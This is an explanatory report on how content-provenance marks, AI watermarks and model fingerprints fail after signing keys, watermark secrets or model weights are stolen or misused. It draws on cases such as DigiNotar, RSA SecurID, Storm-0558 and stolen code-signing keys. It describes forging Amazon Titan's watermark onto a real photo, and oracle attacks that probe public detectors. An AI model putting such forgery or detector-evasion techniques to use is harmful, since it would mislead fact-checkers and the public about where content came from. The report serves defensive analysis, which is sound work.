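# Forged provenance and attribution after the theft of signing keys, watermark secrets or model weights

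## What does a mark of accountability prove, and which secret does it rest on?

A provenance mark is something in or attached to digital content that lets people work out where the content came from. It may be a signed record attached to a photograph, a faint pattern hidden in the pixels of a generated image, or a habit of wording that identifies which language model wrote a text. Fact-checkers and journalists often use one such mark, Google's SynthID watermark, to decide whether AI was involved in making a picture, according to the fact-checking site Lead Stories (2026). Most of these marks depend on a secret, and they can mislead badly once somebody else has the secret or finds a way round it.

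Amazon's image generator, Titan, hides a watermark in every picture it makes. Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), gives customers a tool that reports either no watermark or a watermark with low, medium or high confidence. AWS described the watermarks as "designed to be tamper-resistant". *Attack on AWS Bedrock’s ‘Titan’* (Wickens and Schulz, 2024) describes how two researchers at the security company HiddenLayer added Titan's watermark to a real photograph without visibly changing it, then uploaded it to the tool. The tool reported a watermark with "High" confidence, falsely attributing the photograph to Titan.

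The two researchers extracted the watermark, without stealing anything, from a picture that Titan had edited for them in the ordinary way. On 13 September 2024, AWS changed the system so that Titan marks only the parts of an image that it has altered. The checker had worked correctly, because the image it examined did carry the watermark. The mistake was to infer from the mark that Titan had made the image. That inference is safe only while nobody else can apply the mark.

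### Signatures and certificates

Digital signatures support that step better than watermarks do. Signing begins with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number called a hash, commonly 256 bits long. Changing a single pixel in an image produces a completely different hash. For a sound hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, so the hash can stand in for the file.

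The signer also needs a key pair, two numbers generated together. The signer keeps one, the signing key, secret and can share the other, the public key, with anyone. Software combines the file's hash with the signing key to produce the signature. Anyone can later combine the signature with the public key and check whether the result matches the file's hash.

A small example with RSA, an old scheme still in wide use, shows how signing works. Suppose the public key is the pair 3 and 33, the signing key is 7, and the hash of some file is 5. The signer raises 5 to the seventh power, which gives 78,125, and divides by 33. The remainder, 14, is the signature. To check it, anyone with the public key raises 14 to the third power, which gives 2,744, and divides by 33. The remainder is 5, which matches the file's hash, so the signature is valid. If someone has altered the file, its hash is no longer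 5 and the check fails. An attacker who wants to work out the signing key has to split 33 into its prime factors. That is trivial here, but no published method does it for the numbers of 600 digits or more that real keys use.

A valid signature shows only that the file has not changed since it was signed and that whoever signed it had the key. The signer's identity is not part of the calculation, so a thief who learns the 7 gets the same 14 as the owner, and nobody can tell from the signature which of them signed.

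A certificate authority is an organisation that issues certificates, which are signed statements that a given public key belongs to a named person, product or organisation. The lock in a web browser's address bar relies on the same arrangement. Anyone can set up a certificate authority, so a checking tool keeps a trust list of those whose certificates it will accept.

For images, video and audio, the main system of this kind comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose steering committee has included Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its signed records of a file's origin and edits are called Content Credentials. C2PA bases trust on the identity tied to the signing key, whether a person, an online service or a device such as a camera. According to *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026),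 the tool first looks for a signed record, then checks that the signature is valid and that the signer's certificate is on a trust list, and finally compares the file's hash with the hash in the record.

*Content Credentials* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and Australian, Canadian and British agencies, describes the credentials as claims about content by an entity that verifiably signs those claims. The holder of a valid certificate can sign a false claim, so a file that passes verification may still show something that never happened.

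If a thief copies a signing key before its certificate expires, the authority can revoke the certificate by declaring publicly that nobody should accept it any longer. The declaration protects only people whose checking tools look for it. Photographer Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI-generated image, and in November 2025 Nikon revoked the camera's certificate. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues later ran a signed image of this kind through two checkers (*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, 2026). Adobe's reported the signature as valid and Verifieddit reported it as invalid, but neither mentioned the revocation.

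Revocation also harms honest users, because the owner signed real files with the same key that the thief is now using. Trusted timestamps are meant to separate the real signatures from the forged ones. A timestamp authority, an outside organisation with its own signing key, signs the hash together with the current time. If investigators can date the theft, signatures with an earlier timestamp can remain valid and all others are rejected. To backdate a forgery, the thief would also need the timestamp authority's key. If nobody can date the theft, the timestamps help much less. Timestamps can also keep a signature usable after its certificate expires. Golaszewski and colleagues show an image from a pilot project of Arizona's Secretary of State that passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. They attribute such failures partly to expired certificates.

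### Marks that share one secret

A key pair separates the ability to check from the ability to sign, so the public can check signatures without being able to make them. In older and simpler schemes that rely on a shared secret, anyone who can check a mark can also make one. Suppose a bank's head office and a branch hold the same secret number and use it to compute a short code for each message. The branch recomputes the code, and if it matches, the branch knows the message is genuine, because only head office also has the number. An outsider can't check the code without the number. If the bank hands it over, the outsider learns only that head office or the branch wrote the message, and can now produce valid codes too.

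Most hidden watermarks are faint statistical signals that a generator leaves in its output. The signal may be slight changes spread over the pixels of an image or, in text, a small preference among words that would have worked about equally well. The watermark key determines where the signal goes. A detector with the same key measures whether the content matches the expected pattern more closely than chance would explain, so its result is a degree of confidence. Unlike attached metadata, the signal can survive cropping and ordinary editing. It is weakest in text. Young and colleagues note that paraphrasing can defeat it and that short passages give the detector too little text to analyze.

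The same key both creates and checks watermarks, so a company that wants the public to check its watermarks usually keeps the key on its own servers and returns only a verdict. Google did this with its SynthID detector, which it opened to journalists and media professionals in 2025 and to everyone on 7 October 2026, a launch described in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* (Novak, 2026). An attacker can still submit one altered image after another and learn from each verdict without seeing the key. Young and colleagues call this an oracle attack and want extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before any company opens its detector to the public. Wickens and Schulz had used Amazon's checker in much this way, to tell when they had succeeded.

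A model fingerprint is a trait by which investigators recognise a particular AI model from its output. It can arise without anyone planting it, because models with different training differ in the phrases they use most or the textures they leave in images. A classifier trained on enough samples from each model can tell them apart. Developers can also plant a fingerprint, for instance by training the model to give an odd, prearranged answer to a question that only they know. Young and colleagues use the word "fingerprint" differently, for a hash of a particular image or recording that a company stores and later compares with suspected copies. Such a hash identifies the content but not the model that made it.

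A developer may also train a mark into the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that the model marks its output without a separate step.

### Forgery, removal and misuse

Forgery means putting a valid mark on content that its supposed source did not make. Removal means erasing a mark so that the content no longer points to its source. Wickens and Schulz did both with Titan. After removal, a checker finds no mark, which is weak evidence because most content never had one. The NSA's guidance says that a lack of provenance information should not automatically make media less trustworthy. A forged mark, however, leads the checker to attribute the content to a named party. Forgery can also misrepresent how content was made. Ruhr University Bochum's *Security vulnerability in AI image recognition* shows a real photograph of a dog and a cat to which researchers had added a watermark,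 so that it looked like the work of an AI model. A thief with a camera's signing key could do the reverse and pass off a generated image as a photograph.

Removing a mark often requires no secret. The C2PA design aims to prevent tampering with a signed record, but it doesn't stop someone from deleting the whole record. A stolen signing key is therefore useful almost entirely for forgery. A stolen watermark key helps with both forgery and removal, because knowing where the signal is makes it easier to imitate and to erase.

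A disputed verdict alone is poor evidence of forgery, because a verdict can be wrong or disputed without an attacker. In October 2026 the British charity Full Fact (2026) found that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, though the people who posted them denied this. Detectors make errors, and some photo apps apply AI touch-ups without their users realising.

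Some forgers copy the secret, while others misuse it in place by getting the rightful holder's system to apply the mark. Horshack used a flaw in the camera's multiple-exposure mode to make it sign an image with its own key, which never left the camera. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes the image as a pug piloting a plane. Young and colleagues describe a version that needs no flaw. Someone uploads a real photograph to an AI editing tool, makes a trivial change, and gets it back with a truthful mark that AI edited it. A crude checker then shows the whole photograph as AI-made.

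Misusing a key without copying it requires the holder's system, so the holder can in principle see the misuse in the logs and stop it by repairing the flaw. That is harder when the system is a camera that a customer owns. PetaPixel notes that Nikon's suspension of its signing service only prevented new users from installing certificates. A copied key is worse because the thief can use it on any machine, as often as they like, without the use appearing in the holder's logs.

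A mark can be used to attribute content to a model or to a service. Model attribution is the conclusion that a given model produced the content, whoever was running it. Service attribution is the conclusion that a given company's own service produced it. Everyday language doesn't distinguish the two. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* tells users that a detected SynthID watermark means that "Google's AI" created or edited all or part of the item, and most readers will take this to mean that Google's service did. The difference hardly matters as long as only Google can run the model. But if thieves copy a company's weights and run them on their own machines, a fingerprint match on the output still supports a correct model attribution, while attributing the output to the company's service would be a mistake.

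When a service signs its output after generation, the signing key is not in the weights, so either can be stolen without the other. Thieves who have only the weights cannot produce the signature, but thieves who have only the key can sign another company's output or a real photograph.

| Mark | The secret | Who holds it | What a thief can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | Signing key | The service, camera or phone that signs | Sign any file in the holder's name |
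| Text watermark | Watermark key | The company running the model, and anyone who runs the detector themselves | Produce text that the detector credits to the company; find and undo the signal in real output |
| Image watermark | Watermark key, or the software that embeds and reads the signal | The AI company, sometimes with partners | Make a real photograph pass as AI-made; erase the mark from generated images |
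| Mark trained into weights | Model weights, plus a key or pattern for detection | The developer and any firm that hosts the model | Run the model and get marked output that the company's service never made |
| Statistical fingerprint | None planted; the trait comes from the weights | The developer and any firm that hosts the model | Produce output that matches because the model did make it |

### Four questions to ask of any theft

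The theft of a signing key may go unnoticed, because the owner still has the key and the forgeries look like everything else the owner signs. Young and colleagues describe an attack in which someone signs an AI-generated image with a certificate stolen from a local device and labels it a camera photograph. They write that a careful checker catches the forgery "if the certificate's theft was known and reported". The exposure window is the time from the theft until the checking tools in use reject content marked with the stolen secret. If nobody discovers the theft, the window may stay open indefinitely.

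Nobody can withdraw copied weights, but the holder of a stolen signing key can revoke it, although revocation has the weakness that the Nikon image exposed. A company can change its watermark key for new content, but its detector must keep accepting the old key to recognise old content, so it also accepts forgeries made with that key.

Signatures made before a key was stolen have a fair chance of remaining credible if they carry trusted timestamps. An ordinary watermark carries no independent proof of when it was applied, so once the key is stolen, a genuine older mark may look the same as a new forgery unless the company kept records of what it generated.

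The harm a thief can do with a stolen secret depends partly on how widely it is shared. Google (2025) gives the Pixel 10 phone a new key and certificate for every picture. Google did this for privacy, so that nobody could link two photographs through a common key, but it also means that a thief who copies one key gets the key to only one image. Nikon had no such separation, and after its firmware flaw it withdrew every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* does not indicate whether each company using the SynthID watermark has its own key. In July 2026 anyone checking a ChatGPT image for the watermark still had to use OpenAI's own tool, according to Lead Stories. The public detector now covers Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, with Apple to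 follow. If the companies share a key, a thief who took it from any of them could forge the marks of all.

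## What happened when the keys behind websites and logins were stolen or misused?

Websites and login systems depended on signing keys and shared secrets long before anyone marked AI images, and intruders have stolen or misused them several times. Some of the investigations are public and detailed enough to give the minute at which a forgery was made, while others leave out how the thief got in.

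### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority. Browser makers had put it on their trust lists, so browsers worldwide accepted its certificates as proof of a website's identity. The company also issued certificates for legally binding electronic signatures and for Dutch government services.

*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the report of an investigation by the security company Fox-IT, gives the fullest account of the break-in at DigiNotar. The intruder got in on 17 June 2011 through web servers running outdated software, and on 1 July reached the network that held the certificate servers. After about a week of failed attempts, the intruder produced the first false certificate on 10 July and had produced 283 by midnight. Two later batches of 124 each brought the known total to 531. Some bore the names of the CIA, MI6 and Mossad, according to IEEE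 Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*.

As far as anyone knows, the intruder never copied a signing key. DigiNotar kept its keys in hardware security modules, devices that sign with a key internally and never release it in readable form. To switch a key on, an employee had to insert a smartcard and enter a PIN. But several keys stayed on all the time, which investigators inferred from the revocation lists that DigiNotar's software kept signing automatically. Anyone who controlled a certificate server could have the module sign a certificate, just as the staff did, so the hardware did not prevent the intruder from misusing the keys.

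DigiNotar's staff discovered the intrusion on 19 July, when they repaired a daily check that compared issued certificates with the orders in the office records. Some certificates had no order. The staff revoked the ones they could find, called in an outside firm, and believed by the end of the month that they had contained the problem. They did not promptly tell customers or the authorities. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lists this failure first among three issues. Meanwhile somebody, presumably the intruder, had deleted the record of a certificate valid for every address under google.com.

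From 4 August an attacker used that certificate to impersonate Google in Iran. People who typed in Google's address reached a fake site, most likely because the attacker had planted false entries in the directories that translate web addresses into network locations. Their browsers accepted the site's certificate as valid. Many browsers also checked with DigiNotar's server whether the certificate had been revoked. The server had no record of it and returned "good", the standard reply for an unknown certificate. It sent that reply 654,313 times, to 298,140 internet addresses, and about 95% of the requests came from Iran. The number of people affected is less certain, because several people can share an address and some old browsers didn't check for revocation. The attacker could probably read the victims' email and collect passwords and login cookies for later use.

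A Gmail user in Iran exposed the intruder's certificate on 28 August, when he posted a warning that Google's Chrome browser had shown him. Chrome had an extra check for Google's own sites, beyond the normal certificate check. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day, 50 days after the intruder had made it. Its staff had no record of the certificate, so they had to create another with the same serial number and revoke that one.

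Nobody knew how many forgeries there were, so catching them one by one could not restore trust. DigiNotar kept its logs on the same servers that the intruder controlled, and on one server logging had stopped for eight hours during the night of 2 July. The investigators also found 236 serial numbers that they could not match to any certificate. The software may even have been able to copy an honest customer's certificate, including its serial number and dates, and change only the public key, so an old date did not prove that a certificate was genuine. Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that nobody could rely any longer on any certificate from the affected authorities. On 3 September the Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar, and most browser makers that had not yet done so followed. The company was bankrupt 17 days after the government's decision.

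The databases on the eight servers held roughly 124,000 certificates, including expired and test ones, so the clean-up took far more legitimate certificates out of use than fraudulent ones. Certificates for card payments in shops stayed in use because the smartcard for the authority that issued them had reportedly been in a vault throughout, and the intruder had no way to take it out. The Dutch tax administration also kept using some of its certificates, with extra precautions, because it judged the remaining risk small.

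### Certificate Transparency

Google could not tell that somebody had issued a certificate in its name, and DigiNotar's own records were worthless once an intruder could edit them. In response, Google engineers Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper set out a design called Certificate Transparency in 2013. A certificate authority submits each certificate to public logs run by other organisations, and each log returns a signed, timestamped receipt. Anyone can read a log. Its operator can add entries but cannot quietly change or delete one, because each new state of the log includes a hash that depends on all the earlier entries. Since 2018 Chrome has refused newly issued certificates from public authorities if they lack these receipts.

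A forger in DigiNotar's position would now have to log a false Google certificate, or Chrome would reject it. Once it is logged, Google can see it, usually within a day or so. The log does not stop anyone from issuing a false certificate, and the forger may still get some hours of use out of it. But the log records a date that an intruder at the authority cannot alter, so a backdated certificate would stand out. Developers of AI provenance tools could log signatures on media in much the same way.

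### RSA SecurID, 2011

In the same year, intruders stole a shared secret from the security company RSA, which sold SecurID tokens. These small devices display a number that changes every minute or so. An employee logging in from outside the office typed in the number with a PIN. The tokens did not use the RSA signature scheme, which the company's founders invented.

Each token contained a secret called a seed and computed its number from the seed and the current time. The employer's server did the same computation with its own copy of the seed and let the employee log in if the two numbers matched. Ullrich (2011), in *Lockheed Martin and RSA Tokens*, points out that these random-looking numbers could not be random, because the server had to be able to compute them too. So a thief with the seed could work out every number the token would ever show.

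RSA told customers in an open letter on 17 March 2011 that intruders had extracted "certain information" about SecurID, and that it was confident this did not allow a successful direct attack on any customer. The letter did not mention seeds, the secret keys that SecurID tokens use to generate login codes. Schneier (2021), in *The Story of the 2011 RSA Hack*, wrote that the attackers had copied the seed values. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and private experts, also refers in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) to stolen secret keys for tokens that tens of millions of people were using.

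RSA's reassurance had some basis, because a thief who has a seed still needs the PIN and has to know whose token the seed belongs to in order to get into an account. Ullrich suspected that the attackers might have got some of that information too. On 2 June RSA confirmed that somebody had used the stolen information in an attack on the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, which said it had stopped the attack. In *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives, RSA's executive chairman, Art Coviello (2011), called this the only later use he knew of. He also wrote that RSA had discovered the intrusion while it was in progress, though evidently too late to prevent the theft of the seeds.

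RSA had no certificate to revoke, because the compromised secret was inside the tokens that users carried. In June, eleven weeks after its first letter, the company offered to replace "virtually all" of 40 million tokens, according to Finextra's *RSA offers to replace all SecurID tokens following corporate hack attacks*. The letter that Finextra reprints is narrower. It offers new tokens to customers with concentrated groups of users, typically protecting corporate networks and intellectual property, and offers banks with many scattered consumers help with judging which logins look risky. Dark Reading's *RSA Offers SecurID Token Replacement For Customers In Wake Of Lockheed Hack* reports that Lockheed Martin replaced 45,000 tokens. RSA's parent company, EMC, spent $66 million on replacements and on monitoring transactions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *EMC spends 66 million to clean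 up RSA SecureID*.

A SecurID seed is much more like a watermark key than a signing key, because the same secret both produces the token's number and checks it. A thief could steal seeds from the token, the customer's server or the manufacturer, RSA. A theft from RSA exposed customers even if nobody had touched their own servers. Each token had its own seed, which would have been good protection if RSA had not held so many of the seeds itself. If the tokens had used signing keys, customers' servers would have held no secret to steal, though RSA would still have had to avoid keeping copies of the keys.

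The comparison with watermark keys doesn't hold for old material. A SecurID number is valid for about a minute, and nobody will need to check later whether it was genuine. RSA's customers could therefore throw away the old seeds and lose only the devices, but a company still needs its old watermark keys to recognise old images.

### Forged login tokens in the SolarWinds campaign, 2020

Many organisations have a central identity server that checks an employee's password once and then signs a token, a short statement of who she is and what she may open. Email and other cloud services check the token's signature against the organisation's public key before accepting it. A common format for these tokens is SAML (Security Assertion Markup Language).

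In 2020 hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a back door in updates of Orion, a network management program from the Texas company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed the tainted updates. The hackers then broke further into the networks of a much smaller group, about a hundred companies and nine federal agencies by the US government's count. In some of these networks they copied the signing key from the identity server and used it to forge SAML login tokens. A forged token can identify its user as any employee, including an administrator, and record every login check as passed, so resetting passwords does not help. The security company CyberArk had described the technique in 2017 under the name Golden SAML.

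The security company FireEye, itself a victim, uncovered the campaign in December 2020, more than eight months after the first tainted updates went out. Its staff had looked into an alert about an unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account. Since the forged tokens had valid signatures, investigators had to find them by comparing the cloud service's record of logins with the identity server's record of tokens issued. A login without a matching token was suspicious. This method works only if the organisation kept both records and the intruder did not tamper with them, and an intruder who could steal the identity server's key may well have been able to alter its records too.

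Withdrawing the stolen key took fairly little effort. An affected organisation replaced it twice in quick succession, because the identity server might keep accepting the old key for a while after a single change, and employees had to log in again. Each organisation had its own key, so a thief who stole one could not use it to get into the others.

### Storm-0558, 2023

A single Microsoft key had a far greater reach. In May 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 was using it to sign its own login tokens. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts. The Cyber Safety Review Board associates the group with the Chinese government, and Google's analysts have linked at least one entity tied to the group to the people behind the RSA theft.

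Microsoft should have retired the key by then. It had planned to do so in March 2021, but it still replaced its consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them entirely that year after the manual process led to a major outage. It had no automatic alert for old keys that were still active.

Even so, the key should have opened only consumer mailboxes. But Microsoft had started publishing the public keys for consumer and business accounts in one combined list, and had not properly updated the software that developers used to tell the two kinds apart. The business email system checked the signature, found the matching public key on the list and granted access. Because of this flaw, the stolen key could open practically any mailbox in the world on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service.

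The group selectively targeted 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States, and read their mail. The victims included US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The State Department noticed the intrusion on 15 and 16 June, when its security staff saw signs of unusual access to mailboxes. Some of these signs came from an alert rule the staff had written themselves, called "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence, which few if any of the other victims had. The Commerce Department learned from Microsoft on 23 June that it too was a victim, but it could not look back through that log because nobody had been collecting it.

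Microsoft first assumed that the group had stolen passwords or infected somebody's device. On its advice, British investigators spent two days collecting victims' devices, without result. Microsoft did not discover until 26 June that the tokens were signed with a key that should no longer have been in use. The Board also says that the key was cancelled on 24 June, two days before this discovery, and does not explain the order of events. Storm-0558 turned to phishing almost immediately afterwards, which Microsoft took as a sign that the forged tokens had stopped working.

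Invalidating the key affected hardly any genuine material, because Microsoft's own systems had stopped signing with it. Every token that carried its signature was therefore a forgery, and the investigators could use the signature to trace what the group had done. DigiNotar's investigators could not use signatures this way, because the same keys had signed both genuine and fraudulent certificates on the same days.

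The group could use the stolen key for at least 40 days, from the first known access on 15 May to the key's cancellation on 24 June. That count leaves out any time the group had the key before using it. Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days, so it may have missed earlier use as well. Its staff investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft, including that the attackers had a quantum computer capable of breaking the cryptography. In September 2023 Microsoft announced a probable explanation, that a crash in April 2021 had left the key in a diagnostic file, which the group then reached through an engineer's account. Microsoft soon realised that it had not found any such file containing the key. It told the Board in November and corrected the public statement in March 2024. When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the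 key, or whether it had taken others.

### From logins to published images

Valid signatures fooled the checking systems in the DigiNotar, SolarWinds and Microsoft cases, and people discovered the attacks through other evidence: an order missing from the office records, an extra check in one browser, an unfamiliar phone, a log of opened mailboxes. A forged Content Credential would pass the checks too, and there would be fewer other ways to notice it. A login ends at a server whose owner can record it and compare it with the tokens actually issued. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends building that comparison into the login itself, as Google has largely done, so that the server refuses any token missing from the issuer's database. It adds that this cannot work where another company's service does the checking. Published images are nearly always in that position, because people copy them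 from site to site and check them with whatever tool they have. The company whose key signed the forgery may never see it. By contrast, investigators could estimate the number of victims in Iran because the victims' browsers had contacted DigiNotar's server.

A bigger difference is how long a signature has to stay trustworthy. One service checks a login token, once or over a short period, and then nobody needs it again, so Microsoft could cancel a key without doing much harm to honest users. A news photograph may matter in a court case or an election years after it was signed, and cancelling the key makes it as suspect as the forgeries.

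DigiNotar is the closer precedent, although its customers had a remedy that photographers lack. A website's owner can get a new certificate by proving to another authority that he still controls the site. A photographer can sign her old pictures again, but the new signature shows only that she vouches for them today, not that a particular camera took them in 2021.

Trusted timestamps would help if someone could date the theft. Investigators dated the DigiNotar intrusion to 17 June 2011, so a document with an outside timestamp from before that day was older than the intrusion. Nobody can date the theft of the Microsoft key. If a camera maker or an AI company lost a key in the same way, and that key was created in 2016 and first known to be misused in May 2023, about seven years of signatures would be in doubt, and timestamps could not show which were made before the theft.

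A mix-up like the one in Microsoft's key list could easily happen with media. A checking tool has to confirm that a certificate is on its trust list and that it entitles its holder to make the particular claim. If the tool skips the second check, someone could use a key issued to a photo-editing app to sign an image as a "camera original". A thief would then look for the least protected key on the list, whatever its official purpose.

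The companies' behavior is the part of these cases that carries over most directly. DigiNotar knew about false certificates for almost six weeks before the public did, RSA did not say what it had lost, and Microsoft left a mistaken explanation on its website for six months. How long everyone else is exposed depends largely on how quickly the company discloses the theft, and it has an obvious reason to keep quiet. Even when a company does warn people, they may not believe it. Don Bacon, a US congressman whose personal email the group had read, received a message from Microsoft telling him to change his password. He thought it looked like a fraud, and learned about the break-in a month later from the FBI.

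## How quickly are stolen signing keys noticed and revoked?

The exposure window after a theft lasts until someone discovers the theft, a certificate authority revokes the certificate, and people's checking tools start rejecting it. Discovery took 49 days of the 50-day window for DigiNotar's false Google certificate, and nobody can date the theft of the Microsoft key.

Single cases like these don't show how long the delays usually are. The best measurements come from software. When a software company signs a program, Windows shows the company's name as the verified publisher. Many antivirus products are also less likely to flag signed files, so malware authors want the keys. Signed programs usually carry a trusted timestamp, so the signature on malware can stay valid after the certificate expires, until an authority revokes the certificate. The signature on a timestamped forged photograph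 would stay valid in the same way.

### Stolen software keys

Stuxnet, a computer worm that came to light in 2010, is the best-known example. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) explains that its main purpose was to reprogram industrial control systems and hide the changes from the operators. The worm included drivers (low-level programs of the kind that let Windows control hardware) signed with keys stolen from two Taiwanese companies, Realtek and JMicron.

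A timeline from UT Austin dates the Realtek-signed driver to 25 January 2010. An antivirus company in Belarus reported the malware 143 days later, on 17 June, and the certificate authority VeriSign revoked Realtek's certificate 29 days after that, on 16 July. By then the certificate had expired, according to Softpedia's *New Stuxnet-Related Malware Signed Using Certificate from JMicron*. The next day, the security company ESET found a similar driver with JMicron's signature (*Win32/Stuxnet signed binaries*, 2010). VeriSign acted faster this time and had revoked JMicron's certificate by 22 July, according to ESET's *A few facts about Win32/Stuxnet CVE-2010-2568* (2010).

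Revocation did not stop Stuxnet. Securelist's *Stuxnet signed certificates frequently asked questions* warned that Windows would still load the worm's signed driver without any message, and that revocation only kept the thieves from signing more malware.

In early 2022 the extortion group Lapsus$ broke into the chip maker Nvidia and published two of its code-signing certificates with their keys. The theft became public almost immediately, so the delay in blocking the keys was almost entirely in enforcement. Both certificates had already expired, in 2014 and 2018, but malware signed with the keys appeared within days. Windows accepted drivers signed with them because it makes exceptions for old drivers to keep old hardware working.

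Some of the keys that a ransomware group leaked from the computer maker MSI in 2023 may never be revoked in practice. Some of the leaked keys were for Intel Boot Guard, which checks the signature on the first software a computer runs when it is switched on. The manufacturer burns a hash of the public key into the hardware, and no update can change it. An attacker still needs a way to install forged firmware on the machine, but an affected computer will accept signatures made with the leaked key for as long as the computer is in use.

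OpenAI had to replace a signing certificate in 2026 after an attack on Axios, a software library with about 100 million downloads a week. On 31 March, attackers took over the lead developer's account and released malicious versions. CPO Magazine reports that these were available for only three hours, but that an automated process at OpenAI downloaded and ran them. That process had access to the signing certificate for OpenAI's Mac apps, including ChatGPT and Codex. Hackread's *OpenAI Rotates macOS Certificates Following Axios Supply Chain Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI replaced the certificate and asked users to update their apps before the old one stopped working in May. The delay gave users time to update, but it would also have given a thief who had copied the key weeks to use it.

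### How long signed malware stays valid

*Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, 2017) was the first systematic study of the problem. The researchers used antivirus reports from 10.9 million computers running Symantec's software to look for malicious files that carried a signature. They counted a file as malware only if at least 20 antivirus products flagged it, which left 325 files. Many of these had a signature copied from another program that did not match the file, but 189 had correct signatures, made with 111 different certificates.

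Some criminals steal a company's key, and others trick a certificate authority into issuing them a certificate of their own. The researchers told the two apart by checking what else each certificate had signed. A criminal with his own certificate has little reason to sign legitimate software, so a certificate found on both legitimate programs and malware probably belonged to a real company that had lost control of its key. They judged 72 of the 111 certificates to be stolen. Three more belonged to developers who had signed malware unknowingly, because a virus on their machines inserted malicious code into their programs before signing. In those cases the keys were misused without leaving the developers' machines. The virus spread from 180 infected developer machines to about 93,000 computers.

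The researchers wrote to 23 of the affected companies. Eight replied, and five of those had not known of the abuse. One said that all its developers had access to the machines where it kept its signing keys.

Authorities had revoked only 27 of the 111 certificates. The researchers estimated that 80% of such certificates remain a threat more than 5.6 years after they are first used to sign malware. They used survival analysis, which accounts for certificates still unrevoked when the study ended. The sample was small, though, and the strict threshold limited it to malware that many products already recognised.

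*The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) measured the delay between the day antivirus products first detected malware signed with a certificate and the day the certificate's revocation was published. Revocation lists give the date from which a certificate no longer counts, but not the date on which the authority announced this, so the researchers downloaded 215 lists every day from April to September 2017 and noted when each certificate first appeared. Half the certificates took 38 days or less, but a minority of very slow cases, the longest 1,553 days, pulled the average up to 171 days. These figures leave out certificates that were never revoked. Industry rules asked authorities to act within seven days of a report.

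They also estimated how many misused certificates the security industry had missed, with a method biologists use to count wild animals. Suppose one company knows of 100 misused certificates, another knows of 80, and 40 are on both lists. The first company knows of half the certificates the second found, so it presumably knows of about half of all misused certificates, which puts the total at about 200 (100 × 80 / 40). From Symantec's data and that of the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, they estimated that the two together had seen about 36.5% of the certificates then being used to sign malware. The real share is probably lower, because security companies pass samples to one another, which makes their lists overlap more than they would by chance and lowers the estimated total.

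In *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 11,797 certificates from recognised authorities that had signed malware, most of it after 2017. Authorities had revoked 17.56% of them, compared with 24% in the much smaller sample from 2017. Malware signed with stolen keys first appeared on VirusTotal an average of 66 days after signing. The average was 25 days for malware signed with certificates that criminals had obtained under somebody else's identity.

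The 66 days probably underestimate the time from theft to discovery, because the thief may have held the key for months before using it. The researchers also classed a key as stolen mainly when an authority had given theft as its reason for revoking the certificate, which leaves out every theft that nobody discovered. Owners often seem not to notice a theft, since 78% of the stolen certificates were still used to sign legitimate programs afterward.

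### Keys left in public code

Companies also leak keys by accident, often by uploading them to a public website along with their code. In *Private Key Leaks in the Wild*, Ferry, Valadon and colleagues (2026) measured what happens after such leaks. They work at Google and at GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for secrets. Anyone can see the leaked keys, so discovery is easy and the study mainly shows how owners and authorities behave once the information is available.

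The researchers collected 945,560 different private keys that had appeared since 2021 on GitHub, where programmers share code, and on Docker Hub, where they share ready-to-run software. A private key does not show whose it is, but anyone who has it can compute the matching public key, and the Certificate Transparency logs list the public keys of website certificates. The researchers compared hashes of the computed and logged public keys, and matched 42,690 leaked keys to 139,767 certificates. Of these keys, 2,622 still had at least one valid certificate in September 2025.

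Only 4.5% of the keys matched a certificate in the logs, and the sample is biased. Many of the keys had other uses, such as remote logins, private networks, tests and examples in documentation. The logs cover only website certificates, so a leaked key for signing software or photographs would not have matched. An unmatched key could therefore still be dangerous, and the 4.5% is not an estimate of the share of leaked keys that are dangerous.

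Very few certificate authorities had responded to the leaks. The researchers found only 80 revoked certificates, and just three of these gave a compromised key as the reason. For about a fifth of the valid certificates whose keys had leaked on GitHub, the latest certificate for the key would expire two years or more after the leak. Website certificates rarely last that long, but many owners keep the old key when they renew, so a thief can use the new certificate too. One leaked key had 4,614 certificates over three years.

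The researchers then sent more than 4,300 emails to warn the owners. They had identified 600 organisations and got 54 replies, a rate of 9%. Wrong addresses explain only part of this, because even companies identified with near certainty replied just 36% of the time. Nine companies had programmes that pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. Three of them asked for proof that a leaked key could do harm, and three closed the report without acting.

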